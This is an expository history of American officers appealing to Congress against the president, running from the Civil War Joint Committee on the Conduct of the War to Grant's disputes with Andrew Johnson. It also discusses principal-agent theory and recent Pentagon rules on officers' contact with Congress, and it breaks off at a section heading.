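# Officers Playing Congress Against the President in American Military History

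## How two branches share command of the American military

American military officers work for elected civilians in two branches of government. The president commands them. Congress funds them, writes the rules they live under, questions them in public and, through the Senate, approves appointments to senior posts. When the two disagree about military policy, an officer who dislikes the president's decision can take the case to Congress, as prominent officers have done since the Civil War. Some got the policy they wanted and some lost their jobs, though both could happen to the same officer.

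Scholars discuss these episodes as part of civilian control, the rule that elected officials and their appointees decide military policy and officers carry it out. Hardly any American officer disputes the rule, but it leaves open which elected officials an officer should follow when they disagree, and the Constitution does not clearly settle the question.

Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy of the United States", and of the state militias when they are in federal service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) points out that the framers did not define the powers that come with the title, or how far Congress may influence the way a president commands. Article I is more specific about the powers of Congress, which declares war, raises and supports armies, maintains a navy, and makes rules for the government and regulation of both.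 Congress may not vote money for an army for more than two years at a time, so each newly elected House must decide again whether to pay for one.

The law professor Rosa Brooks explains in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that the framers saw a capable military as the main potential threat to the new republic and split authority over it so that no one would hold all of it. They also wanted wars run competently. Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist 74, in a passage that the legal scholar John Yoo quotes, that the direction of war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand".

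In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase tried to draw the line between the two branches' powers. He wrote in a concurring opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Congress's military powers quotes the passage and acknowledges that the line has proved hard to define. The extremes are clear enough, though. An officer who objects to a budget is disputing a matter for Congress, while one who objects to a campaign plan is disputing a matter for the president.

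### The end run and its four routes

An end run is an officer's appeal to legislators, directly or through others, to change or block a policy of the president or the defense secretary. Officers talk to Congress constantly, but most of this is not an end run because it supports the administration. For example, presidents send officers to Capitol Hill to argue for bigger defense budgets.

Testimony is the most visible route. The House and Senate armed services committees, which write defense law, routinely call officers to testify. *Called to Testify*, a survey of more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House committee between 1975 and 2016, found that 31 to 55 percent of witnesses were uniformed, depending on the Congress. Officers bring information that members lack and prestige that both members and civilian officials lack. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, wrote that senior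 officers have "special credibility with Congress, the public, and even the media". Senators also ask nominees for senior military posts to promise to give Congress their own professional opinion even when it differs from the administration's (the personal-views pledge), so an officer who contradicts the president under questioning can say that the Senate required it.

A brief remark at a congressional hearing can influence defense debates. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the Pacific, told a senator that the Chinese threat to Taiwan could materialize "in the next six years". Defense planners were soon arguing about the "Davidson window". His remark was in line with the direction of administration policy. It is harder to establish how often testimony embarrasses a president, because *Called to Testify* counts who appeared but not how often witnesses broke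 with the White House.

Private contact between officers and legislators leaves fewer traces. Each service has an office of legislative affairs, and the defense committees have direct access to senior officers that other committees lack with the agencies they oversee. General Wesley Clark, who commanded American forces in Europe in the late 1990s, made a practice of flying out to meet every visiting congressional delegation and giving its members a personal view of the theater. He found that Congress "depended heavily on personal relationships". In private, an officer can give a legislator the detail needed to act, such as which budget line to restore or what to ask the secretary next week, and the legislator can use it without naming the source.

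Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restricted officers' contact with Congress in October 2025. A memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, requires prior approval from the department's legislative affairs office for all official dealings with Congress. The rule covers even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body of top service officers that advises the president. The services had previously managed their own communications with Congress, according to AJC's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the change a "pragmatic step" toward more accurate and responsive answers. The memorandum exempts the department's inspector general and does not affect statutory rights to communicate with Congress. Those include the right of the service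 chiefs, the top uniformed officers of each service, to bring recommendations to Congress themselves.

Officers can leak what they could not say openly, disclosing government information to the press or to a member of Congress without authorization. An anonymous document lacks the prestige of an officer's rank, so members have to judge it on its contents. Leaking is also the most dangerous route for the officer. In October 2026 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Pentagon's top military planner. An unnamed official quoted in CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* said that Sylvia was accused of leaking classified information about the wars in Iran and Ukraine. The alleged leaks were to the media, but members of Congress learn what to ask partly from newspapers.

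Serving officers can find allies outside the chain of command, most obviously retired officers, who keep their rank and reputation but have no post to lose. In 2006, dozens of them called for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to resign. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) note in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* that the retired officers were echoing complaints serving officers had already made off the record. Officers rarely rely on one tactic. Sulmasy and Yoo write that in the 1993 fight over gay service members, the military lobbied Congress, coordinated with retired officers and leaked threats of mass resignation, all within a few months.

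In exchange, Congress can offer officers money, laws, hearings and some protection. Money is the most direct, because a committee can fund what the president tried to cut. A law lasts longer, but its effect depends on its wording. In December 1991 Congress repealed the statute that barred women from flying combat aircraft. The repeal permitted such assignments but didn't require them, and the Pentagon kept barring women as a matter of policy until President Clinton ordered the services to open combat aviation in 1993. Hearings put an officer's views on the public record and force the administration to respond.

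Protection is the weakest of the four. Whistleblower statutes cover some communications with Congress, and friendly senators can make a dismissal embarrassing, but neither chamber can stop the president from removing an officer from a post.

### What the president can do about it

The president's mildest response is a reprimand, which warns the officer but leaves him or her in the post. A transfer sends the officer to a post too remote or too minor to carry influence in Washington. Relief removes the officer from the post but does not necessarily end the officer's career. If the officer is a service chief near the end of a fixed term, the president can avoid the drama of relief by declining to reappoint. The harshest response is a court-martial, a military criminal trial. Even here the president relies on Congress, which enacted the Uniform Code of Military Justice under which officers now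 stand trial. The president implements the code through a manual of procedure.

*Civil-Military Relations in Transitions* (Allen, 2017) also describes a quieter penalty, in which a defense secretary stops listening to a chief, who then serves out the term without influence.

The president's most important power over officers is relieving them of command, because it requires no trial and no one else's consent. When General David McKiernan, the American commander in Afghanistan, disagreed with the Obama administration over its new strategy in 2009, officials asked him to retire quietly. McKiernan reportedly answered, "You're going to have to fire me," and they relieved him of command.

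President Trump has used the power far more freely. Brooks writes that in the first two months of his second term, Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Navy and the Coast Guard, the vice chief of the Air Force and the top military lawyers of three services. By 2026, CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* listed at least 20 people, including civilian officials and people who left on their own. Most of these departures had no known connection with an appeal to Congress, but they show how easily a president can dismiss officers.

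### Why disagreement gives an officer room

Political scientists use principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, to explain how an end run can work despite that power. A principal gives a task to an agent, and problems arise because the principal cannot monitor the agent perfectly or without effort. Here the president and Congress are principals and the officer is the agent. Deborah Avant, in a 1994 book on military change, treated the two branches as separate principals. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003), the best-known application of the theory to the American military, simplified them into one.

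Suppose the president wants an army of 10 divisions, Congress wants 16, and the law sets the number at 14. Each side prefers numbers closer to its own, and a new law needs the agreement of both because the president can veto it. The current number is 4 away from what the president wants, so the president would accept anything from 6 to 14. It is 2 away from what Congress wants, so Congress would accept anything from 14 to 18. Only 14 is acceptable to both principals, so an army chief of staff who likes 14 is safe from new legislation.

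Any law from 10 to 16 would be stuck in the same way as the one at 14. The agent has discretion within that range, which narrows as the principals' positions get closer.

| President wants | Congress wants | Figures that no new law can dislodge | Fate of a law set at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 10 to 16 | Stays |
| 13 | 15 | 13 to 15 | Stays |
| 10 | 12 | 10 to 12 | Falls to between 10 and 12 |
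| 12 | 12 | 12 only | Falls to 12 |

If Congress wants 12, it still disagrees with the president, but both want fewer than the 14 the chief prefers, so the chief loses that army. A chief who fears this has a strong reason to make an end run around the president by testifying, briefing members of Congress and encouraging retired friends to write articles to keep Congress at 16.

The reasoning comes from *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast wrote with environmental regulators in mind. Their version has three players, the House, the Senate and the president, and policy varies along two dimensions, so the safe zone is a triangle rather than a segment of a line. As long as an agency stays inside the triangle, at least one of the three will prefer what it did to any proposed correction and will block the change.

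They also found that correcting an agency that strays outside the range between its two principals' preferences does not usually restore the original bargain. In the army example, suppose the chief could build 18 divisions. Both principals would agree on a cut, but Congress would hold out for 16 and refuse to go below 14. A chief who overshoots might therefore end up with more divisions than the old law allowed.

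Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, extended this kind of analysis to a broader model of policymaking by several institutions. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action*, provides evidence that agencies behave as the theory predicts. Using data on dozens of agencies over 24 years, Napolio finds that agencies work together when doing so lets them exploit gridlock and lax committee oversight, and that the resulting policies tend to stay in place.

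*More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021), by an Air Force major, tests the claim that an agent gains freedom when its principals disagree, and finds two cases where the Air Force lost anyway. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an aging ground-attack plane. President Obama agreed, but Congress, led by members with A-10 bases in their states or districts, prohibited it year after year. The numerical example suggests that the split didn't help because disagreement protects whatever is already in place, and the Air Force wanted a change. In the other case, the Air Force wanted to keep its space units, and for two years a majority in Congress resisted creating a separate service for them. The disagreement ended after President Trump campaigned for a Space Force and Congress came to support it, and the new service was created in December 2019.

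The model also ignores veto overrides, even though Congress could enact 16 with two-thirds of both houses. It treats Congress as one person with one favorite number, when several committees compete to oversee the same agency. The political scientist Joshua Clinton and colleagues (2014) found that the more committees are involved, the less influence Congress has relative to the president.

The largest omission is the power of dismissal. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a president can fire the head of an agency without asking the House or the Senate, and so is in a stronger position than Congress. The deadlock protects the legal requirement for 14 divisions, but the president can still relieve the chief who argued for it. The successor will need the Senate's consent, though, and senators will ask for the same promise of candor.

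## Civil War generals and the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War, 1861–1865

During the Civil War, a Union general who disliked Abraham Lincoln's choice of commander could complain to the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War, a panel of senators and representatives that met in secret and often disliked the same commanders.

Congress created the committee in December 1861, after months of defeats. In July, senators had watched the Union army flee from Bull Run. On October 21, Confederate troops trapped a smaller Union force against the Potomac River at Ball's Bluff, Virginia, and nearly half of its 1,700 men were killed, wounded or missing. The dead included their commander, Colonel Edward Baker, who was also a senator from Oregon and a close friend of Lincoln. Meanwhile, General George McClellan, who led the Army of the Potomac, the main Union army in the East, showed no sign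 of attacking.

Senator Zachariah Chandler of Michigan proposed an inquiry into the two defeats, and Senator James Grimes of Iowa widened it to the whole war. According to *Joint Committee on the Conduct of the Civil War*, a history from the Levin Center, a law school center on congressional oversight, 7 of the Senate's 10 remaining Democrats supported the inquiry. The House agreed unanimously and without debate. Senator William Pitt Fessenden of Maine told his colleagues that the military was under their command and said, "We are not under the command of the military of this country."

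### How the committee worked

Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio chaired the committee, which had five Republicans and two Democrats. Wade and Chandler were Radical Republicans, who wanted the war to destroy slavery as well as restore the Union. None of the original members had significant military experience. The historian Bruce Tap, in *The Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War*, argues that members expected generals to charge the enemy head-on because they did not understand how much rifled weapons favored a defender behind earthworks. Members also distrusted West Point graduates and suspected the loyalty of generals who did not share their views on slavery.

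The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War* counts 272 committee meetings over four years. The committee did not require a quorum, so one or two members could question a witness alone. Members took testimony behind closed doors and forbade witnesses to talk to the press, but regularly leaked to newspapers themselves. From April 1863 they also published reports, which eventually filled eight volumes, including the testimony.

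These rules favored accusers. A general under attack could not bring a lawyer or face the officer accusing him, and usually could not read the testimony until the committee published it. Wade also claimed a kind of immunity for witnesses. In a March 1864 letter printed in *Gettysburg Campaign Part I*, a volume of the government's war records, he wrote that "every witness must feel himself perfectly free" to answer. He added that nobody could seriously think of calling a witness to account for what he told the committee.

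### What generals and members did for each other

Committee members wanted evidence against commanders they considered timid or soft on slavery, and many officers could provide it. Nearly every senior Union general testified, according to HistoryNet's *A Congressional committee kept a close eye on Union generals*, and many used their testimony to defend themselves or damage a rival. General Abner Doubleday told the committee what Wade and Chandler already suspected, that "no man who is an anti-slavery man or an anti-McClellan man" could expect decent treatment in the Army of the Potomac.

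In return, members campaigned for officers whose politics they liked. In August 1861, General John C. Frémont, the commander in Missouri, had declared the slaves of rebels there free. Lincoln revoked the order because he feared its effect on slave states that had stayed in the Union, and he removed Frémont in November. House investigators had also found irregularities in how Frémont's department bought supplies. The committee took up his case to get him another command, and in March 1862 members leaked his written defense to the *New York Tribune*. Lincoln gave him a new department in the mountains of Virginia, where Stonewall Jackson beat him that spring.

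The committee had less success against McClellan. In January 1862 its members pressed Lincoln to replace him with Irvin McDowell, who had lost at Bull Run. When Wade tried again in March, Lincoln asked who should take over, and Wade said anyone would do. By Tap's account, Lincoln snapped, "Wade, anybody will do for you, but I must have somebody." Lincoln removed McClellan in November, but the U.S. Senate Historical Office concludes that he did so on his own terms and largely disregarded the committee.

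The committee did its worst damage to Brigadier General Charles Stone, Baker's superior at Ball's Bluff. One witness swore that Stone had ordered Baker across the river without enough boats, but could not produce the order. Stone was also rumored to be corresponding with Confederate officers, and he had allegedly returned escaped slaves to their owners, which was legal but enraged the Republicans. The members gave the testimony to Secretary of War Edwin Stanton, and soldiers arrested Stone around midnight on February 8, 1862. In a letter in *West Virginia*, another volume of the war records, Stone described 49 days of solitary confinement and repeated requests for charges or a trial that no one answered. Attorney General Edward Bates feared a precedent for "congressional interference with the command of the army", according to Civil War Months' *The Ordeal of Charles P. Stone* (2022).

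Stone owed his release to Congress too. Civil War News' *A Military Mystery* describes how Senator James McDougall added a clause to a bill entitling an arrested officer to hear the charges within 8 days and to be tried within 30. The army freed Stone on August 16, after 189 days, without ever charging him. He returned to service, but his career never recovered and he resigned in 1864.

### Sickles against Meade

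By early 1864 the committee's members wanted to replace General George Meade with Joseph Hooker, a favorite of the Radicals. Lincoln had given Meade Hooker's command, the Army of the Potomac, three days before the Battle of Gettysburg in July 1863. Meade beat Robert E. Lee there, but Lee's army escaped across the Potomac, and Lincoln shared the members' doubts about Meade's pursuit.

Three generals had grievances against Meade. Daniel Sickles had moved his corps well forward of the Union line on July 2, against Meade's orders. The Confederates nearly destroyed the corps, and Sickles lost a leg. When he recovered, Meade refused to give him back his command. Doubleday had taken charge of another corps when its commander died on the first day, but Meade replaced him that evening. Daniel Butterfield had lost his post as the army's chief of staff.

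Sickles testified first, on February 26. He and Doubleday told the committee that Meade had planned to retreat from Gettysburg instead of fighting there. The accusation helped Sickles because, if Meade had been about to leave, Sickles's advance looked less like disobedience and more like the move that saved the battle.

On March 3 Wade and Chandler called on Lincoln and Stanton and demanded Meade's removal. According to the committee's journal, reprinted in the regimental history *Picket Duty; Wishing Time Away*, they suggested Hooker as his replacement but would accept anyone Lincoln thought more competent. They warned that they would have to publish the testimony unless things changed soon. Senator Morton Wilkinson of Minnesota made the retreat charge on the Senate floor that same week.

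Meade knew nothing about this until March 4, when he came to Washington on other business and found the whole town discussing it. He testified the next day. Wade, the only committee member present, assured him that there were no charges and that the committee was merely compiling a history of the war. Meade talked for three hours and denied ever ordering a retreat. When Wade invited him to add anything else, Meade answered that he could add much more "if I knew what other people have said", according to Civil War Months' *Meade v. Historicus*.

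The dispute moved to the newspapers a week later, on March 12, when the *New York Herald* printed a long account of Gettysburg by a writer who used the name "Historicus". *Gettysburg Campaign Part I* reprints the account. Historicus claimed that Sickles had rescued the army, and that Meade had decided to retreat on July 2 and Butterfield had written out the order, though Meade never issued it. Historicus also pointed to a real document, a circular of July 1 in which Meade planned a defensive line along Pipe Creek, about 15 miles from Gettysburg.

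Meade was sure that Sickles was behind the article. General Henry Halleck in Washington also had "no doubt" of it, but told Meade that he would never prove it and should ignore Sickles, who would enjoy a newspaper quarrel. Meade asked the War Department to make Sickles say whether he endorsed the article and, if he did, to convene a court of inquiry, a formal military investigation.

Meade also wrote to the generals who had attended his council of war on the night of July 2. John Gibbon replied that he had never heard Meade say "one word in favor of a retreat", and that he would have heard it, since the room was no more than 10 feet square. John Sedgwick and Alpheus Williams remembered the council the same way. Their letters are good evidence about the council, but Historicus had said the order was drafted earlier that day.

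Butterfield then testified that Meade had told him to draw up the order. Meade returned to the committee on April 1 to deny it. In a March 20 letter to his wife, which Civil War Notebook reprints, he had privately conceded that Butterfield drafted something, and thought he might have told Butterfield to study the roads in case the enemy forced the army back. The draft was most likely a contingency plan. Meade's staff found no such order in the army's records, and Henry Hunt, the artillery chief, testified that he had never heard of one.

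Meade had his own friends in Congress. He had written to Senator Reverdy Johnson to defend himself, and Johnson was showing the letter around. Stanton officially asked Meade what authority he had to write to a senator about military affairs. Meade answered that he needed none to write privately to a friend. Stanton later said that he had asked the question for Meade's own good, because Johnson's politics made him a harmful ally, and that he would show Meade's answer to members of Congress who inquired. Meade counted one Republican and both Democrats on the committee as warm friends.

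Lincoln turned down the court of inquiry on March 29. In a letter printed in *Gettysburg Campaign Part I*, he told Meade that the country knew he had done good service and that "it is much better for you to be engaged in trying to do more". Stanton gave Meade a less flattering reason, that a court might clear him without convicting Sickles.

Meade kept his command. Tap points out that Meade had won a tremendous victory at Gettysburg, while Hooker had lost badly at Chancellorsville two months earlier. Lincoln had also just made Ulysses S. Grant general in chief, and Grant planned to travel with the Army of the Potomac, where he could supervise Meade in person. Meade offered to step aside for someone of Grant's choosing, but Grant declined.

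Alfred Pleasonton, the cavalry commander, had criticized Meade before the committee. When Meade asked him what he had said, Pleasonton offered to share a summary if the committee approved, but Wade refused. Stanton had long wanted to remove Pleasonton, but Meade had always objected. That March Meade told Stanton he would no longer object, and Pleasonton promptly lost his command. Meade did not say in his letters to his wife whether the testimony was the reason. General David Birney, another critic, visited Meade in April to insist that he had never been a partisan of Sickles.

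### Persecution or oversight

Emerging Civil War's *A Civil War Witch Hunt* (2015) reprints part of the committee's report, which drew partisan conclusions but included enough evidence for a reader to dispute them. Meade believed that attacking Lee's lines beside the Potomac would have ended in disaster. The committee replied that no other general who testified agreed with him, and listed five who thought an attack would have wrecked Lee's army, including Birney and Gouverneur Warren. But it also printed Warren's recollection that he had never seen the corps commanders "so unanimous in favor of not fighting". It said that Birney had urged immediate pursuit, but printed Butterfield's minutes of a July 4 council at which Birney advised against following Lee along his line of retreat.

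Bruce Tap thinks the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War did its job badly. In his view, members prejudged their cases, encouraged junior officers to attack their superiors, split the high command into factions and produced no useful legislation. William Pierson, an earlier historian quoted in Civil War News' *Report on the Conduct of the War*, wrote that by 1864 the committee was "an anti-administration organization". Harry Truman's Senate committee in the Second World War reportedly vowed not to repeat its mistakes, according to *Over Lincoln's Shoulder* (2009), a review of Tap's book.

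The Levin Center admits that the committee treated military witnesses unfairly but considers it a model of fact-based, bipartisan oversight. It credits the members with exposing the Confederate massacre of Black soldiers at Fort Pillow and the killing of Native Americans by US troops at Sand Creek. It also credits them with helping to pass two laws in July 1862 that freed many slaves and let Black men enlist. It quotes Lincoln's secretaries, John Nicolay and John Hay, who called the committee "always earnest, patriotic, and honest". HistoryNet quotes the rest of their sentence, in which they also called it "often hasty and unjust in its judgements".

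The Levin Center stresses that members of both parties signed nearly every report. The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because much of the committee's influence came from private lobbying, and Wade and Chandler demanded Meade's removal when three of the seven members were on his side. The favorable verdict on the committee best fits its atrocity investigations, and even Tap agrees that the Fort Pillow report strengthened northern resolve. Tap has the better case on generalship, because the members knew little about tactics and relied on witnesses who wanted the accused general's job or their own jobs back.

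Lincoln clearly gave way to the committee on two officers, Frémont and Stone, both in early 1862. He would not let it choose the commander of the Army of the Potomac, the most visible post in the war. Members believed that they had at least made him judge his generals more carefully. They may have, but he had his own reasons to doubt McClellan and to regret Lee's escape. After the war Congress went further and passed laws to restrict how President Andrew Johnson, one of the committee's original members, commanded the army.

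## Grant between Congress and Andrew Johnson, 1866–1869

After the Civil War, Congress wanted the army to govern the South on terms that President Andrew Johnson, the army's commander in chief, opposed. Ulysses S. Grant, the general of the army, had to decide how far to help each side.

Johnson, a Tennessee Democrat who had stood by the Union, became president after Lincoln's assassination in April 1865. That summer he set up new governments in the defeated states under rules that kept freed slaves from voting. He expected Congress to seat the members those states elected, but the Republicans refused because they believed Congress should set the conditions for a state's return. The 1866 elections left them with enough seats to override Johnson's vetoes.

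In the first Reconstruction Act, of March 2, 1867, Congress divided ten southern states into five military districts. Under this act and its supplements, the general in charge of each district supervised the registration of voters, including Black men, and the election of new state governments. But the president chose and commanded the five generals, so he could weaken the law by appointing lenient men or telling strict ones to do less.

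### The Mexico mission

Grant was at first a useful ally to Johnson. In the late summer of 1866 he joined the president's speaking tour before the congressional elections, but he soon tired of the speeches. He told his wife he thought them "a National disgrace", according to the National Park Service's *Ulysses S. Grant is Appointed Secretary of War Ad Interim*.

On October 12 Grant wrote to General Philip Sheridan, who commanded in New Orleans, warning that Johnson might soon want to declare Congress "illegal, unconstitutional, and revolutionary". Grant had already quietly ordered weapons moved out of southern arsenals. Anderson (1931), in *Grant and Johnson 1865-1869*, a thesis sympathetic to Johnson, prints the letter and describes a false story that the *Philadelphia Ledger* had published the day before Grant wrote it. The paper's Washington correspondent had made up questions about whether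 Congress was lawful, which Johnson had supposedly asked his attorney general. Anderson could not establish whether Grant believed the story.

On October 17 Johnson proposed sending Grant to Mexico, where French troops were keeping an emperor in power. Grant would serve as military adviser to an American envoy who was leaving to join the rival republican government. Johnson also called General William T. Sherman, who was friendlier to his southern policy, to Washington. Grant concluded that the president wanted him out of the way, and Sherman later wrote that he was sure of it.

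Grant declined by letter on October 21, saying that the duty was diplomatic and he was unsuited to it. Within days Johnson summoned him to a cabinet meeting and had the secretary of state read him the instructions anyway. When Johnson asked the attorney general whether Grant was ineligible, Grant stood up and answered that he would obey any legal military order, but this was a civil office and "No power on earth can compel me to do it". After he walked out, Johnson tried once more through Secretary of War Edwin Stanton, this time with a request instead of an order. Grant refused again, and Sherman went in his place.

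Kori Schake, a scholar of civil-military relations, dates this quarrel to February 1866 in The UnPopulist's *If Forced to Choose, Our Military Leaders Should Follow the Law* (2026) and writes that Attorney General James Speed ruled in Grant's favor. Grant's letter of October 21 rules out February. By October, Henry Stanbery had replaced Speed, and in Anderson's account nobody in the room answered Grant. The correct date also makes Grant's refusal easier to understand, since he had told Sheridan only days earlier that he feared a move against Congress.

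Grant was inconsistent about using troops around elections. That same October, Johnson wanted more soldiers near Baltimore, where the parties were fighting over voter registration. Grant objected to sending troops into a loyal state on the eve of an election. The following July, when conservatives threatened trouble at an election in Tennessee, he recommended sending troops. Anderson reads this as bias toward the Republicans, and it is hard to reconcile the two positions any other way.

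By early 1867 Grant was supplying Congress with evidence of violence in the South. In January he asked the head of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for former slaves, for authenticated cases of murder and other violence against freed people and Unionists. He wanted to recommend martial law wherever the courts did not protect them. Stanton sent the material to Johnson in mid-February, while Congress was debating the Reconstruction bill, and it then reached Congress. Formally, it answered a request for such facts that legislators had made to the president months earlier, but Navy Secretary Gideon Welles suspected that Stanton had coordinated the timing with Republican members.

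The House version of the bill would have let Grant appoint the district commanders, but he urged Congress to leave that power with the president, and the Senate did so.

### The Command of the Army Act

On the same day as the Reconstruction Act, Congress limited how Johnson could command the army. It put the limits in section 2 of *An Act making Appropriations for the Support of the Army*, the army's annual spending bill. As Osborne explains in *The 39th Congress restricts the ability of the White House to dismiss*, Johnson could not risk vetoing the army's funding. He signed the bill but protested that the section was unconstitutional.

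The section, usually called the Command of the Army Act, first fixed the general's headquarters in Washington. The headquarters had been there since April 1865 under the War Department's *General Orders, No. 64*, but the president could cancel that order and send the general elsewhere.

It then required the president and the secretary of war to issue all orders "relating to military operations" through the general, or through the next in rank if he was unable to act. Schake writes that such orders needed Grant's approval, but the text gave him no veto. He would still see every order on its way to a district commander, so Johnson could not lawfully send one without Grant's knowledge.

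The next clause protected Grant personally by barring the president from removing, suspending or relieving him, or assigning him to duty elsewhere, without the Senate's prior approval, unless Grant requested it. The wartime committee had never been able to offer its favorite generals such protection.

The remaining clauses voided any order that violated the section and made an officer who issued one guilty of "a misdemeanor in office", a phrase close to the Constitution's grounds for impeachment. An army officer who knowingly passed on or obeyed such an order faced 2 to 20 years in prison, which gave every subordinate a strong reason to ask where an order had come from.

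Another section of the same law disbanded the militias of nine former Confederate states, which left the army without a lawful military rival there.

George Boutwell, a Massachusetts congressman, said in his memoirs that Stanton was behind the command clause. He recalled that Stanton sent for him in December 1866 and told him privately at the War Office that he was more disturbed than at any time during the war. Stanton said that orders had gone to the army without his knowledge or Grant's, and he feared that Johnson would recognize a rival Congress of southern members and northern Democrats. Boutwell drafted the provisions "under his dictation" and took them to Thaddeus Stevens, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, which accepted them.

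If Boutwell's account is right, a member of Johnson's cabinet secretly wrote the law that restricted Johnson's power. Boutwell was hardly neutral, since he helped prosecute Johnson's impeachment and later served as Grant's Treasury secretary. But he credits Stanton with work he could have claimed for himself, and Anderson accepts his account. Boutwell does not say that Grant asked for the clause or knew about it beforehand.

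### Advice to the district commanders

Grant influenced Reconstruction mostly through letters to the generals in the South. When Sheridan removed several Louisiana officials in March 1867, Johnson declared that district commanders had no such power. Grant approved of the removals but told Sheridan to make no more unless they were absolutely necessary. He also warned that the White House wanted to replace Sheridan, and said that he and Stanton would oppose it.

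In April Grant wrote to General John Pope, who commanded another district, that he could not give Pope orders in civil matters. He could only offer his views "for what they are worth" and warn Pope about opinions in Washington. Adam Badeau, Grant's secretary, later admitted that parts of the letter might in ordinary times have led to a court-martial for insubordination.

In June the administration sent the commanders an opinion by Stanbery that registration boards had to accept any man's oath that he was qualified to vote. Pope asked Grant whether this was an order. Grant replied, "Enforce your own construction of the military bill until ordered to do otherwise." He reasoned that the opinion had not come in the form of an order and that Johnson could not have meant it as one. Sheridan wrote to Grant that the opinion opened "a broad macadamized road for perjury and fraud", and Republican newspapers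 published his letter.

Grant could defend each step as obedience, because Johnson had not ordered anything. But he surely knew what Johnson wanted, and his reading of the opinion let the commanders do the opposite. Congress soon settled the matter in Grant's favor with a further act that gave commanders explicit power to remove officials, subject to his approval, and gave him the same power.

### What Grant told the House Judiciary Committee

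The House had meanwhile opened an impeachment inquiry, and in July 1867 its Judiciary Committee called Grant as a witness. Schake dates the testimony to December 1867, and Rodman (2025) repeats that date in a review of Schake's book, *The State and the Soldier*. Anderson dates it to the spring of 1868. Neither date fits the committee's calendar, since it recommended impeachment on November 25, 1867, by five votes to four. Osborne records that the House rejected the recommendation on December 7. The catalogue entry for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Testimony taken before the Judiciary Committee* also assigns the evidence to sessions that ended before the December 1867 session began.

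The error matters because Grant was only general of the army in July, but by December he was also acting secretary of war. Had he testified then, he would have been a member of Johnson's cabinet testifying in a case against the president.

According to Rodman, Schake considers Grant's testimony the most trying moment in the history of American civil-military relations and says that Grant told the committee that Congress was the controlling authority. The extracts in Boutwell's memoirs are more limited. Members asked whether Johnson had talked about admitting representatives from the rebel states. Grant answered that he had heard Johnson ask in speeches why southern members and their northern allies should not be the Congress if together they had a majority, but added, "I did not hear him say that he would recognize them as the Congress". Boutwell writes that Grant also regarded the state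 governments Johnson had set up as temporary and subject to the action of Congress. That view concerned who could readmit a state, a narrower question than who commands the army.

### Acting secretary of war

On August 1, 1867, Johnson told Grant that he meant to remove Stanton and Sheridan. Grant protested in writing the same day. He warned Johnson that Congress had passed the Tenure of Office Act of March 2 largely to protect Stanton. The act required the Senate's consent to remove officials whom the Senate had confirmed. Johnson could suspend Stanton while the Senate was in recess, but Stanton would return if the Senate later rejected the suspension.

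Johnson suspended Stanton on August 12 and made Grant acting secretary. Grant had told Stanton that he would accept the offer only to keep the department away from one of Johnson's followers. Schake thinks Grant should have refused. By taking the post as a serving general, he spared the president and the Senate from having to fight out the appointment themselves.

Even in his new post, Grant could not save Sheridan. Congress had protected the general of the army, but the president still controlled his subordinates' assignments. When Johnson ordered Sheridan's transfer on August 17, Grant asked him to reconsider, arguing that in a republic "the will of the people is the law of the land". Johnson replied that he was not aware the people had ever voted on where Sheridan should serve. Grant carried out the order, though he told the commanders not to reinstate the politicians Sheridan had removed.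 Johnson's *Executive Order* of December 28 replaced Pope and a fourth district commander, Edward Ord. Pope's district went to George Meade, whom the wartime committee had tried to ruin.

The Senate took up Stanton's suspension in January 1868. Accounts of what happened next come mostly from the angry letters between Grant and Johnson, printed with Johnson's *Special Message* of February 11. On Saturday, January 11, Grant went to tell Johnson that he had read the Tenure of Office Act closely and would have to leave if the Senate reinstated Stanton. By his own account, he said that the act was "binding on me, constitutional or not", unless a court overturned it. Johnson answered that the act did not apply because he had appointed Grant under the Constitution. Schake adds that Johnson offered to pay Grant's fine of up to $10,000 and serve his prison term of up to five years.

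The Senate rejected the suspension on Monday. Grant gave up the office on Tuesday, and Stanton moved back in.

Johnson accused Grant of breaking a promise either to hold the office until a court ruled or to hand it back before the Senate voted, so that Johnson could appoint someone else. Johnson said that Grant had admitted this in front of the cabinet, and five cabinet members supported his account. Grant wrote, "I made no such promise", but conceded having told the cabinet that Johnson might have understood him that way. The five men all served Johnson, but they had been at the meeting, and Grant had probably given the president more encouragement than he later acknowledged.

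The Tenure of Office Act explains why Grant would not keep the office after the vote, but not why he didn't resign a few days earlier, which would have broken no law. Grant gave his reason on February 3. He had taken the post because he feared Johnson would otherwise appoint someone hostile to the Reconstruction laws, and he would not surrender it to such a person now. He had therefore accepted Johnson's appointment in order to obstruct his policy.

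Johnson next tried to cut Stanton off from the army. On January 19 he told Grant to disregard Stanton's orders unless he knew that they came from the president. Grant twice asked for this in writing, and Johnson complied on January 29. The next day Grant replied that Stanton had received no instruction limiting his authority, and that until he did, Grant would assume the president had authorized any War Department order issued in his name. This left Johnson's instruction with no effect. When Johnson charged him with insubordination, Grant answered that he had never intended to disobey "any legal order of the President distinctly communicated".

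Grant sent Stanton copies of his correspondence with Johnson. The House asked for the correspondence on February 3, and Stanton delivered it the next day. Grant marked his harshest letter, which accused Johnson of trying to destroy his character, for inclusion in the file.

### General Emory and the ninth article

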